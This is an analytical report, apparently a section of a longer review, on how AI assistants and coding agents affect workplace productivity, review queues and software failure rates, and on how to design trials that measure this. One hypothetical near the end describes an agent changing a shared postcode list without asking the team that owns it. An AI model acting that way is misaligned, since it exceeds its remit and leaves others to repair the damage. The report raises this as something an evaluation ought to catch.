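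The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work they receive is workslop. At $50 an hour, $186 a month covers about two instances. Two instances would be 15.4% of the total only if a desk worker received about 13 pieces of work a month, which seems far too few.

The survey is therefore decent evidence that many office workers believe they are fixing problems caused by their colleagues' use of AI, but it doesn't reliably measure what this costs.

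### Time saved and time spent correcting

Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, studied people who use AI. HR Dive reports that Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 leaders and employees for the study in November 2025, all at companies with at least $100 million in revenue and 150 employees. The respondents were active users of AI, according to IT Brief UK's *AI 'productivity paradox' as rework erodes time gains* (2026), so the survey leaves out people who had tried it and given up.

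In the survey, 85% said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. According to Quartz, Workday estimates that users lose about 37% of the time saved to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. Workday emphasizes this loss in its press release, although users still keep about 63% of the time saved. It blames the loss on "generic tools", an explanation that favors the specialized tools it sells.

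Organizations may not keep the hours their employees save. Suppose an employee saves 60 minutes by having AI draft a report, then spends 22 of them correcting it, for a net saving of 38 minutes. If a colleague then needs 50 minutes to find and fix the remaining mistakes, the two of them together lose 12 minutes. Workday's estimate includes the employee's corrections but leaves out the colleague's. BetterUp's survey covers the colleague's time without measuring the employee's savings, and because it questioned different people, subtracting one result from the other would not give the net effect.

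Both surveys also depend on people's estimates of their own time, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial with software developers.

### What Danish employment records add

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI chatbots, including customer support workers, office clerks, accountants and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, so they could check workers' claims. They then compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT launched.

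The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The 2025 version ruled out average effects larger than 1% (FlowingData, 2025). The March 2026 version, which has a new title and follows workers through December 2024, rules out effects larger than 2%. The result also held for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

Chatbots may still have saved time, because earnings and hours do not measure output. A salaried clerk who finishes a report early usually stays at work and does something else, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The findings are consistent with a gain in output that did not raise pay, but also with a gain that checking and correction used up. Telling which happened would require records of finished work, which the study does not have.

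The survey answers are more useful for showing where new work appears. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. Among those whose employers promoted them, about 17% had. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

About 4% of people who did not use chatbots also reported a new workload because of AI, rising to 10% among teachers, who mostly had to watch for and respond to students' use of it. Humlum and Vestergaard drew a representative sample and sell nothing to employers, so this is better evidence than BetterUp's that AI moves work onto other people. It suggests a smaller problem, but the two results are not directly comparable because receiving one bad report in a month is much more common than having a new workload, and BetterUp's American survey took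 place almost a year later.

### Which settings resemble software delivery?

The software findings are most likely to apply where people share a limited queue, errors take time to appear, and someone other than the author has to fix them.

| Setting | Shared queue | When errors appear | Who fixes them | Best evidence on extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who answer chats with AI drafts | Yes | In the chat, or when the customer returns | Often another worker | Randomized experiments |
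| An agent with human backup | Yes, for the backup | Late in the chat, or when the customer returns | The supervising worker | A randomized experiment |
| Reports and slides for colleagues | Sometimes, as when one manager approves everything | When a colleague relies on them | The colleague | Self-reports only |
| Notes and drafts for one's own use | No | Usually while the author is working | The author | Self-reports only |

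Customer service has all three features, yet the Alibaba experiments found no overall rise in repeat contacts. One likely reason is that customers determine how many problems need attention, so a faster support agent doesn't create more work the way a coding agent can by doubling the number of pull requests. The time it saves can go to customers who are already waiting. Most chats also don't build on earlier ones, so mistakes don't accumulate as they can in code.

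The software evidence applies to customer service mainly as a caution about what to measure. Faster handling did not mean that more problems stayed solved, and the agent's results on its own chats were misleading about its effect on other chats.

Reports and presentations have more in common with code. AI can produce them in any quantity with little effort, their readers have limited time, and a wrong figure in one can end up in several others. An office could therefore develop the same review backlog as a software team. But the evidence on correction time in offices is all people's own estimates, and none of these studies followed documents from author to reader to count how many were sent back or how many errors went uncaught.

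## Is the instability temporary, and why does it differ between organizations?

The best evidence on whether the instability is temporary comes from software delivery, where records cover several years of AI use. Failures might rise at first, then fall as people learn the tools and strengthen the weak steps in their workflow. They might persist because people can review only so much code. Or the result might depend mostly on how well a team worked before it had agents. Each explanation could be partly right, but they call for different decisions. A company that expects the instability to pass can wait, while one that faces a lasting limit has to restrict the number of changes or find another way to check them.

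### An early dip before the gains

In its 2026 report on return on investment, DORA predicts that most organizations will go through a J-curve, in which performance dips after they adopt AI and later rises above its starting point. It gives three causes for the dip. Developers take time away from their normal work to learn the tools. They also have to check AI's output, and there is more of it to check. DORA calls this added work the "verification tax". Finally, the steps that follow coding, such as testing and approval, have to expand to handle the extra changes.

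DORA regards the higher instability in its 2025 survey as part of this dip, because it has seen the same pattern when companies adopted other practices, such as continuous delivery. But it surveyed different people each year, so its data can't show whether any team recovered. DORA also thinks the dip's depth and length are unpredictable, so a company that still has more failures after 18 months can't tell whether to keep waiting.

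Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* traces the idea to the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who showed that measured productivity often falls at first when firms adopt a technology with many uses. Using data on American manufacturing for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that firms that used AI in production lost productivity and profit at first and gained later. These firms also held more half-finished goods, much as software teams with agents have more pull requests waiting for review.

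That study is good evidence that a productivity dip can be real and temporary, but it covers factories before the current generation of AI and doesn't measure failures. Productivity can recover once people have learned the tools, whereas failures caused by a higher volume of changes will continue while the volume stays high, unless each change becomes safer.

### A loss of $344,000 in a calculator

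DORA's report comes with a calculator, which it illustrates with an invented company that has 500 technical staff. One part estimates what failed deployments cost:

yearly cost = deployments × change fail rate × hours to recover × cost per hour of downtime.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments a year | 50 | 56 |
| Change fail rate | 5% | 6% |
| Failed deployments a year | 2.5 | 3.36 |
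| Hours to recover from each | 4 | 4 |
| Cost per hour of downtime | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly cost | $1,000,000 | $1,344,000 |

In DORA's example, the company loses an extra $344,000 a year. All of these numbers are illustrative rather than measured, including the rise from 5% to 6%, and DORA asks users to enter their own figures.

About a third of the loss ($120,000) comes from deploying more often, although DORA attributes the loss to the higher failure rate. Even if the rate had stayed at 5%, 56 deployments would have cost $1,120,000. The starting rate of 5% is also low, since about 64% of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey put theirs above 8%.

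DORA describes the rise in instability as temporary, but the calculator applies the 6% rate to the whole year. It enters the productivity dip separately, as a 15% loss for three months that costs the company $3.3 million. A user who expects failures to return to normal after three months too would have to work out an average rate for the year.

Even with both costs included, the company earns a 39% return in its first year, from $11.6 million in benefits on an $8.4 million investment. Nearly all of the benefit is time saved for developers, worth $11 million, or 12.5% of the staff's total cost. With the other figures unchanged, the return would disappear if AI saved less than about 9% of their time, or if the change fail rate reached about 21%. The result depends mostly on the estimate of time saved rather than on the failure rate.

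According to InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment*, DORA treats the downtime loss as a reason to invest in automated testing and small batches rather than to delay adoption. That may be sound advice, but DORA wrote the report with a Google Cloud team that helps companies adopt AI, and Google would lose business if customers stopped because of an early rise in failures.

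### CircleCI's figures for 2025 and 2026

A better way to test the J-curve is to compare records from different dates. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, published two sets of figures in 2026. Both count runs of automated series of steps. CircleCI calls these series workflows, but they are called pipelines here to avoid confusion with the wider workflow of people and tools.

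Powell and Schmitt reported in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (February 2026) that average daily pipeline runs had risen 59% in a year. The increase was 97% for the most active 5% of teams but only 4% for the median team, and the bottom quarter had no measurable increase.

The median team's runs rose 15% on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where developers work on changes. They fell 7% on the main branch, the shared code into which developers later merge those changes. Even for the top 10% of teams, runs on the main branch rose only 1%, compared with 26% for the top 5%.

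*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, reports that in August builds on the main branch were failing less often and teams were fixing them sooner, but most teams were not delivering any faster.

| | February report | Third-quarter report |
|---|---|---|
| Month of data | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Sample | 28.7 million pipeline runs | More than 22 million pipeline runs |
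| Success rate on the main branch | 70.8%, the lowest in over five years | Recovered from that low |
| Time to repair a broken main branch | 72 minutes for the typical team, up 13% in a year | Shorter |
| Feature branches | Median team's runs up 15% in a year | 40% more active pipelines a day than in the first quarter |
| Main branch | Median team's runs down 7% in a year | 17% more active pipelines a day than in the first quarter; the median one still runs about 1.7 times a day |

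The two samples probably don't match, so the apparent start of a recovery from the bottom of a J-curve may not be real. If activity was rising, the same customers under the same rules should have produced more than 28.7 million runs in August, not about 22 million. Summer holidays are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The February sample included only projects with at least two contributors and pipelines that ran at least five times, so a different rule could change both the total and the success rate.

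The measures of activity also differ. In February, CircleCI reported the change in how often pipelines ran. The 40% and 17% increases are in the number of pipelines active on a typical day, which grows whenever a customer starts a new project. Multiplying the two sets of increases together would therefore not give a valid estimate of growth since 2024.

A failed run on the main branch is also different from a failed deployment. If the online shop's tests catch a broken postcode check after the merge, the run fails but customers never see the fault. Better success rates are therefore weak evidence about instability in DORA's sense. Monthly incidents more than doubled in Faros' newer data, so builds may have become more reliable without services doing the same.

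The evidence that delivery stayed flat is weak too. If the median pipeline kept running 1.7 times a day but its success rate rose from 70.8% to 80%, successful runs would increase by 13%. An organization could also deliver more by starting new projects, each with its own pipeline, even if the median pipeline ran no more often. Run counts don't measure how much work is delivered, since a main-branch run may carry one small fix or a month of work.

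CircleCI suggests that companies use agents to start more work instead of finishing more. By Little's law, each change would then take longer to finish. Limiting the number of open changes would shorten that time but would not by itself increase the number finished.

Even if builds did recover, the cause may have been better agents rather than teams learning to use them. Agents improved a great deal between September 2025 and August 2026, and better agents write fewer changes that break the tests. If learning caused the recovery, each team should improve some months after it adopted AI, whereas if better agents caused it, early and late adopters should improve at about the same time. CircleCI's averages combine early and late adopters, so they can't show which explanation is right. The cause matters to a company that has not yet adopted agents, because it could avoid a dip caused by poor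 tools by starting later.

### A ceiling set by human review

The J-curve depends on the steps after coding catching up. Chen and Stratton simulated what would happen over five years if review didn't catch up. According to Woodruff, their November revision projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review stays at its current pace, but will rise 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

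Simple arithmetic shows why the two results are so far apart. Suppose drafting takes a share *s* of the human work on each finished change, and review takes the rest. If AI makes drafting *k* times as fast and review *m* times as fast, and people can move freely between the two, then

growth factor for output = 1 / (*s*/*k* + (1 − *s*)/*m*).

If review does not speed up (*m* = 1), output can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), even if drafting becomes instant. A 57.8% limit on the increase in output would mean that review makes up about 63% of the current work on each change. If both steps speed up equally, output grows by the same factor, without limit. A 341.4% increase over five years would then require both steps to become about 35% faster each year.

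Chen and Stratton's model also accounts for the quality of drafts. But any model of this kind depends heavily on two assumptions: that every change still needs review, and that the scenarios differ mainly in review speed. As a rough comparison, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of all development work. If AI made that part instant and changed nothing else, output would rise by 33% to 54%, not far from the simulated ceiling. The remaining work includes meetings, debugging and understanding requirements as well as review, so faster review alone might not produce the larger gain.

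The simulation models throughput, not incidents. Limited review capacity can still lead to instability if a company responds by reviewing less. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data mostly let changes wait, while the company that He and colleagues studied let more changes through without a substantive human review. Woodruff worries that the prospect of a 341.4% gain will push managers toward the second response. Approval times fall whether reviewers work more efficiently or stop reading, so a manager who tracks only those times could not tell which had happened.

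There is little sign so far that the limit is easing. Woodruff reports that after firms adopt agents, changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer and the review itself takes 58.5% longer. A heavier workload for reviewers would explain the longer wait, but it would not necessarily make each review take longer.

The limit may be temporary. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer and colleagues also concluded that human bottlenecks hold back releases, but expect better AI to relieve them. Their results give some support for this, since interactive agents raised releases above the ceiling implied by their model of autocomplete. Review would be the most valuable of the later steps to speed up.

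### Can AI reviewers remove the limit?

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev. 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, but only 14% said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently. Review capacity was still the biggest bottleneck for 45%. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people think review capacity is scarce.

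Adopting an AI reviewer may change little if a team seldom uses it. Most firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI review tools, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. The tools wrote 23.3% of comments. If both percentages cover the same set of pull requests, the tools left, on average, more than twice as many comments on each pull request they reviewed as the average pull request received in total. Someone has to read those comments and decide which ones matter, so an AI reviewer can add to human work as well as replace it.

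The strongest field evidence that AI review can relieve the bottleneck comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. AI reviewed most pull requests there and the share of reverts did not rise, although many faults never lead to a revert. Osmani works on a much smaller scale, using agents to sort incoming pull requests on open-source projects, and finds that this saves considerable time. Sorting is a smaller task than approval because a person still decides what to merge.

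Human reviewers' behaviour may be changing for reasons other than agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Without the comparison group, these changes would have looked like an effect of the agents. Developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer. Some developers in the comparison group could have used AI privately, in which case the study would understate AI's effect.

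In controlled tests, results depend heavily on the choice of reviewer. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* describes a study in which Claude and Codex reviewed and corrected each other's answers to coding problems.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, correcting Codex | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Codex, correcting Claude | 3 | 13 | −10 |

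Claude was the more accurate of the two models in this test. Adding a second model from another developer therefore does not guarantee better code, even if it makes different errors, because a weaker reviewer may "correct" code that was already right. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third responded to the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score on SWE-bench Pro tasks did not change significantly.

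None of these studies measured how many faults reached customers because an AI reviewer had the same blind spot as the AI author. A company could measure this by having people recheck a random sample of changes that an AI reviewer had approved, then comparing how often the reviewer missed faults in code written by the same model, by another model and by people. Until someone does, the field evidence supports using AI reviewers to handle more changes, but not treating their approval as an independent check.

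### Do strong teams gain more from AI?

DORA's explanation for the differences between organizations is that AI is an amplifier, which magnifies the strengths of good teams and the problems of struggling ones. Its AI capabilities model lists seven conditions that help a team benefit:

- a clear policy on AI that everyone knows
- well-managed data
- internal information that AI tools can use
- strong version control
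- work in small batches
- a focus on users' needs
- a good internal platform

Small batches make failures easier to trace. If the online shop releases ten changes together and the checkout breaks, the team has to work out which one caused the failure, and a rollback removes the nine good changes along with the faulty one. Version control makes rollbacks possible by keeping earlier versions, and frequent commits give the team more points to return to, but a rollback cannot recover an order that the faulty version failed to record.

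An internal platform is a shared set of tools that all of an organization's teams use to build, test and release software. If the platform releases every change to 1% of users first, fewer users are exposed to a faulty change, and no team has to build that protection itself. The benefit grows with the number of changes, so a good platform should matter more once agents increase that number. But a fault in the platform can stop every team at once.

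These mechanisms are plausible, and small batches and rollbacks were useful long before AI. It is harder to establish whether AI amplifies the differences between organizations. Suppose AI raises a strong team's change fail rate from 4% to 5% and a weak team's from 16% to 20%. The gap grows from 12 percentage points to 15 even though both rates rose by a quarter, so a wider gap does not prove that the stronger team handled AI better.

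The direction of causation is also unclear. A good platform may keep releases stable, but a team with stable releases also has more time to improve its platform. Good management may also lead to both, along with better choices of AI tools.

CircleCI likewise describes AI as amplifying existing strengths, because the most active teams pulled further ahead. By August, the top 5% of main-branch pipelines ran 10.4 times as often as the median one, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter. But CircleCI defines the top group by how much it runs, so a team that suddenly doubles its activity can enter it, and the teams in the group may differ from one period to the next. The figures show that activity is becoming more unequal, but not that teams which were already strong gained the most.

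Comparing companies by size is more useful, because CircleCI does not define size by performance. In the February report, companies with 2 to 5 employees and those with more than 1,000 did best. Companies with 21 to 50 employees took almost three hours to repair a broken main branch, nearly four times as long. Powell and Schmitt suggest that these companies have outgrown the simplicity of a small team but lack the systems of a large one. This explanation fits DORA's emphasis on platforms, but the same gap could have existed before AI.

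McElheran and colleagues offer stronger evidence that an organization's characteristics matter. The early losses they attribute to industrial AI fell mainly on older businesses and were smaller in those with a growth strategy. For current AI, the Digital Data Design Institute's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* introduces a field experiment on firm performance and argues that having access to AI is not the same as knowing where to use it. Such experiments can separate the effect of a practice from successful firms' greater tendency to adopt it. Neither study tests whether small batches or a better platform reduce the failures that come with coding agents.

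Adopting agents can also erode a team's habit of working in small batches. Pull requests grew larger both among Faros' customers and at the company that He and colleagues studied. A team that was strong when it adopted agents may therefore be weaker a year later, unless it limits the size of changes.

Some of the differences may come from the kind of work organizations do rather than from their practices. DORA cites research from Stanford University in which AI raised productivity by 35% to 40% on simple tasks in new programs, but often by 10% or less on complex work in old ones. A start-up and a bank could follow identical practices and get different results, because the start-up is writing its first checkout page while the bank is changing a payment system that other programs have depended on for 20 years.

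## How can agents be evaluated at the level of a whole workflow?

None of the software studies described so far gave agents to randomly chosen teams and compared both finished work and failures in production. Such a trial is possible but harder to design than a test of a tool used by one person, because agents also affect colleagues who don't use them.

### What researchers have proposed

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed evaluating AI at three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the wider system around them, such as a single clinic or an economy. In the online shop, the first layer would test whether an agent can write the postcode fix, the second whether the reviewer notices its mistakes, and the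 third whether customers run into more broken checkouts.

The framework draws on safety engineering, where testing each component separately can miss failures caused by how components and people interact. It covers harms such as misinformation but does not specify measures of throughput or instability. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found few outside the capability layer.

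*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly divides agent evaluation into technical capability, system efficiency and organizational value. It measured whether agents completed tasks and how much time and memory they used. It left organizational value, which includes supervision, correction and the cost of errors, to field studies.

Wang, whose specification supplied the earlier bottleneck example, says more about how to judge a change to a workflow. Suppose a team wants to send routine pull requests to automated review. It would first write down who may make the change, what to compare it with, how long to follow the results, what it costs and when to reverse it. Then

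effect of the change = expected outcome with it − expected outcome without it − any costs not already counted.

Wang has tested the specification only in simulations and on the public records of three pull requests to Flask, a Python web framework. The simulations used invented parameters and left out queues and review capacity. The pull request records yielded 56 events, such as reviews and test runs, but did not show who had authority to approve the changes, how much effort the work took or whether AI was involved. A company would have to start recording this information before it could run the evaluation. Wang also proposes a field trial that randomizes review rules across similar streams of work, but has not run it.

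*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proposes following each software change from the original intention to operation, because one change may involve several agents and pull requests. It also leaves field tests to future work.

One company has repeatedly evaluated a deployed agent, though outside software development. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. The average score appeared to level off when a stricter reviewer joined. Two reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches, so Zhang and Esposito could estimate and remove the difference in strictness. The adjusted score rose by about half a standard deviation. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which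 is independent evidence that the agent improved.

The study measured one agent's reliability but not the workload of the people around it, and it had no comparison group. Its warning about reviewers still applies to software. A company that judges agents by how often reviewers approve their code could mistake the effect of a new reviewer for worse performance by the agent.

### Why randomizing individual developers gives a biased answer

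The obvious trial is to give agents to a random half of the developers and compare the two halves, which works only if one developer's agent doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and a shared review queue is a clear source of it.

Suppose ten developers share one reviewer, and each submits 0.6 changes a day without an agent and 0.72 with one. As in the earlier queue model, the reviewer can complete ten reviews a day and sends back 20% of submissions.

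| Developers with agents | New changes a day | Average total time in review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.5 days |
| 1 | 6.12 | 0.53 days |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.71 days |
| 10 | 7.2 | 1.25 days |

In a trial that gives agents to five of the ten developers, the agents lengthen review time by 0.21 days for everyone, because all changes wait in the same queue. Developers with and without agents both average 0.71 days, so a researcher comparing the two groups might conclude that agents have no effect. Giving agents to all ten developers would lengthen review time by 0.75 days.

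*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) defines the spillover as the change for untreated people when others receive the treatment, which is 0.21 days here. It defines the total treatment effect as the outcome when everyone has the treatment minus the outcome when nobody does, which is 0.75 days here. A company deciding whether to adopt agents needs to know the total effect, but the ordinary trial doesn't measure either the total effect or the spillover.

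Spang and colleagues found the same problem at Netflix, which had limited the data rate of its videos to relieve congested networks. They ran a trial on each of two similar network links, limiting 5% of the traffic on one and 95% on the other. Within each link, limited videos downloaded about 5% more slowly than unlimited ones. But limited videos on the 95% link downloaded 12% faster than unlimited videos on the 5% link. The limit had relieved congestion for all the videos on its link, including the unlimited ones, so comparing videos within a link showed a slowdown when the limit actually sped up downloads.

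In software, the bias could also hide some of an agent's damage or some of its benefit, because the agent affects the comparison group too. It might harm that group by flooding the queue, or help it by reviewing colleagues' code.

The result of a workflow trial also depends on the number of reviewers. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) modelled trials in which participants need help from limited staff, such as support workers who contact tuberculosis patients when they stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. If a researcher enrols more participants without adding staff, waits eventually lengthen and the benefit shrinks. Beyond some point, a larger trial is less likely to detect the benefit. A trial of coding agents with plenty of reviewers could find a gain that disappears when the whole company adopts the agents.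 Boutilier and colleagues recommend publishing the level of service with the result, which for coding agents would mean the number of reviewers and how long changes waited for review.

### Randomize teams, stagger the start or switch by period

To reduce interference, a company can randomize whole teams. This works well if each team has its own reviewers, code and releases. If several teams share them, the company should assign those teams as one unit. Some interference will remain, because nearly all teams use the same internal platform and call on the same specialists in an emergency. Larger units reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

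Companies have run trials like this with an earlier tool, GitHub Copilot's autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of them from 2022 and 2023. Microsoft randomized some developers individually and others by team, Accenture randomized individuals, and a third company gave teams access at different times. Developers who used the tool completed 26% more pull requests a week. Even with nearly 5,000 developers, the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

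*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users, so a trial also has to record who uses it. In Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft later ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group wanted access.

With a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets agents. All teams start without them and receive them in random order, a design medical researchers call a stepped wedge trial. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, this design is more efficient than ordinary randomization of groups because it also compares each group with itself. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls it a valid choice when an organization has to introduce a change in phases anyway, as many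 companies do with agents.

The main weakness of a staggered rollout is that the data without agents come mostly from earlier months, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains. A better model or a quiet holiday season could then look like an effect of adoption. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing teams with and without agents in the same month, but Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2016), in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, cite a review in which 67% of published trials had not adjusted for trends over time. It also leaves no comparison group once the last team has agents, so a staggered rollout can miss harm that takes a year to appear.

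The third option is to switch agents on and off for everyone who shares a queue. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with a new pricing method. Giving the new prices to only some drivers would affect the other drivers' business, so the company switches the whole city between methods at random times. A software group could similarly use agents only in randomly chosen fortnights.

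Switching creates a different problem, carryover, in which one period affects the next. In ride-hailing, the effect of a price increase usually fades within an hour or two. In the queue example, nine changes are in review on average when all ten developers use agents, and three when none do. After agents are switched off, the reviewer would need about three days to work through the extra six. A fault may take weeks to cause an incident, and code written with agents remains after they are switched off. Switching therefore works well for studying review times but poorly for studying incidents, and it can't show whether agents make code harder to change.

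Longer periods reduce carryover, but Spang and colleagues note that each period then counts as roughly one observation. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes switching several groups in a balanced pattern to gain precision. Developers may also refuse to work without agents, as some did in METR's second experiment.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
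|---|---|---|
| Randomize individuals | Many people to compare | Colleagues affect each other through shared queues |
| Randomize teams | Includes effects within a team | Needs many teams, and some effects cross between them |
| Stagger the start | Every team gets agents, and each is also compared with itself | Changes over time can look like effects of agents |
| Switch by period | Works with few groups | Queues, faults and code carry over |

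For most companies, a staggered rollout is the most practical choice, while switching suits a narrower question about review. A company with only a few teams can match them by size or past failure rate, then randomize within each match. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, recommend matching or similar methods when there are few groups, because the groups could otherwise be very different by chance.

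### How many teams does a trial need?

Suppose a company wants to detect a rise in the change fail rate from 5% to 6%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. It also tests at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if agents make no difference. If all deployments were independent, the number needed in each group would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94] / (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150.

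The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would therefore take about four times as many deployments.

Deployments from one team are not independent, because they share the same people, code and tests. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variation that lies between teams. At a 5% failure rate, an ICC of 0.02 means that teams' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the sample needed. With 200 deployments per team,

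design effect = 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.98.

Each group then needs 8,150 × 4.98 ≈ 40,600 deployments, or about 203 teams, so the whole trial needs about 406.

Running the trial for longer helps little, because extra deployments give a better estimate of each team's own rate but do not reduce the differences between teams. With 400 deployments per team, each group would still need about 183 teams, and no number of deployments would bring that below 163.

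The result depends heavily on the ICC, and 0.02 is only an assumption. Each group would need about 446 teams at an ICC of 0.05 and about 850 at 0.10. The failure rates reported in DORA's 2025 survey vary enough to imply an ICC above 0.25, but they come from different companies and include errors of memory. Teams within one company are probably more alike. A company should estimate the ICC from its own records before it plans a trial.

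How long pull requests stay open varies greatly between projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated an ICC of 0.39 for this measure among agents' pull requests in 392 public repositories, after accounting for the pull request, the agent and some features of the repository. At that ICC, 200 pull requests from one repository contain about as much information about the overall average as two or three independent ones. Russo also reports an ICC of 0.26 for rejection, but it is on a different scale, so it cannot be used in the formula above.

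Smaller organizations can look for a larger change. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 430 deployments per group before adjusting for the design effect, or 11 teams per group after adjusting for it with an ICC of 0.02. The formula underestimates the number of teams needed when there are so few, so adding a few more would be wise. Such a trial could detect a serious deterioration but would probably miss a rise to 6%.

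Comparing each team with itself also removes lasting differences between teams. In the best case, about 40 teams instead of 406 could detect the original rise from 5% to 6%, with 200 deployments per team in each condition. This assumes that a team's rate would otherwise stay constant and that nothing carries over from one condition to the next, so a real trial would need more teams. Even in the best case, a single team with 200 deployments a month would need almost seven years. A small company therefore has to combine its results with those of other companies to study failure rates, but it can study something more frequent, such as reviewer hours, on its own.

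### A minimum set of outcomes

No single measure can represent the workflow, because a team can improve one measure by making another worse. A useful trial would record at least the following.

| Outcome | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | Requests completed and in use, grouped by size | A team splits one request into several |
| Lead time | Time from first commit to deployment, and separately from request to use | Developers delay the first commit |
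| Review load | Reviews, reviewer hours and the share of changes that no person reviewed | Reviewers save time by reading less |
| Change fail rate | Failed deployments and total deployments | Trivial deployments lower the rate |
| Incident count and severity | Incidents a month, customers affected and duration | Staff stop reporting small incidents |
| Recovery time | Time until the service works normally again | Staff close an incident too soon |
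| Effects on other teams | Delays, repairs and customer contacts that others have to handle | The costs are missing from the trial team's records |

The change fail rate is especially easy to distort. Suppose an agent adds 200 trivial deployments, such as spelling corrections that never fail, to a month with 200 deployments and ten failures. The rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, but customers still experience ten failures. This can happen unintentionally, because agents make small changes so easy that their number may grow. A company can detect the problem by also tracking failures per month and per finished request, and by choosing its main measures before the trial begins.

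The records also have to cover work that nobody reviewed. In Wang's example, a new rule cuts errors from 20% to 10% in the half of cases that people check. Errors in the other half might also fall to 10%, lowering the overall rate to 10%, or they might rise to 50%, raising it to 30%. The checked cases look the same either way, so someone has to inspect a random sample of the unchecked cases to find out which happened.

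Mistakes that reviewers catch are worth counting too. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents doing company work, found that scoring only the final outcome missed errors that were caught later in the workflow, and that catching them depended largely on one check. If a team later weakened that check, the workflow's earlier good outcomes would make it seem more reliable than it was.

*Harder Than the Task* includes criteria for effects on other teams, such as whether the agent handled dependencies properly and respected confidentiality and other people's right to make decisions. In the online shop, an agent might finish its own task sooner by changing the shared postcode list without asking the delivery team, but that team might then have to repair the labels.

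Severe incidents are usually too rare for a trial to measure well. Suppose a six-month trial compares 40 teams that use agents with 40 that don't, and a team normally has one severe incident every two years. The teams without agents would have about ten severe incidents in total. Even if agents doubled that number, the trial would miss the increase slightly more than half the time. A company therefore needs safety limits that don't depend on statistical proof.

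### Gradual release, error budgets and stopping rules

A company can limit the damage by giving agents to a few teams first and expanding in stages. Spang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a separate trial in which a different share of people get agents. If results for people without agents change as that share grows, interference is a likely cause, although other events during the expansion could also explain the change.

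The effect of agents can look deceptively small early in a rollout. In the queue example, the first agent lengthens review by 6%, while ten agents lengthen it by 150%. To see the effect of full adoption without exposing the whole organization, a company can give agents to everyone in one group that has its own reviewers.

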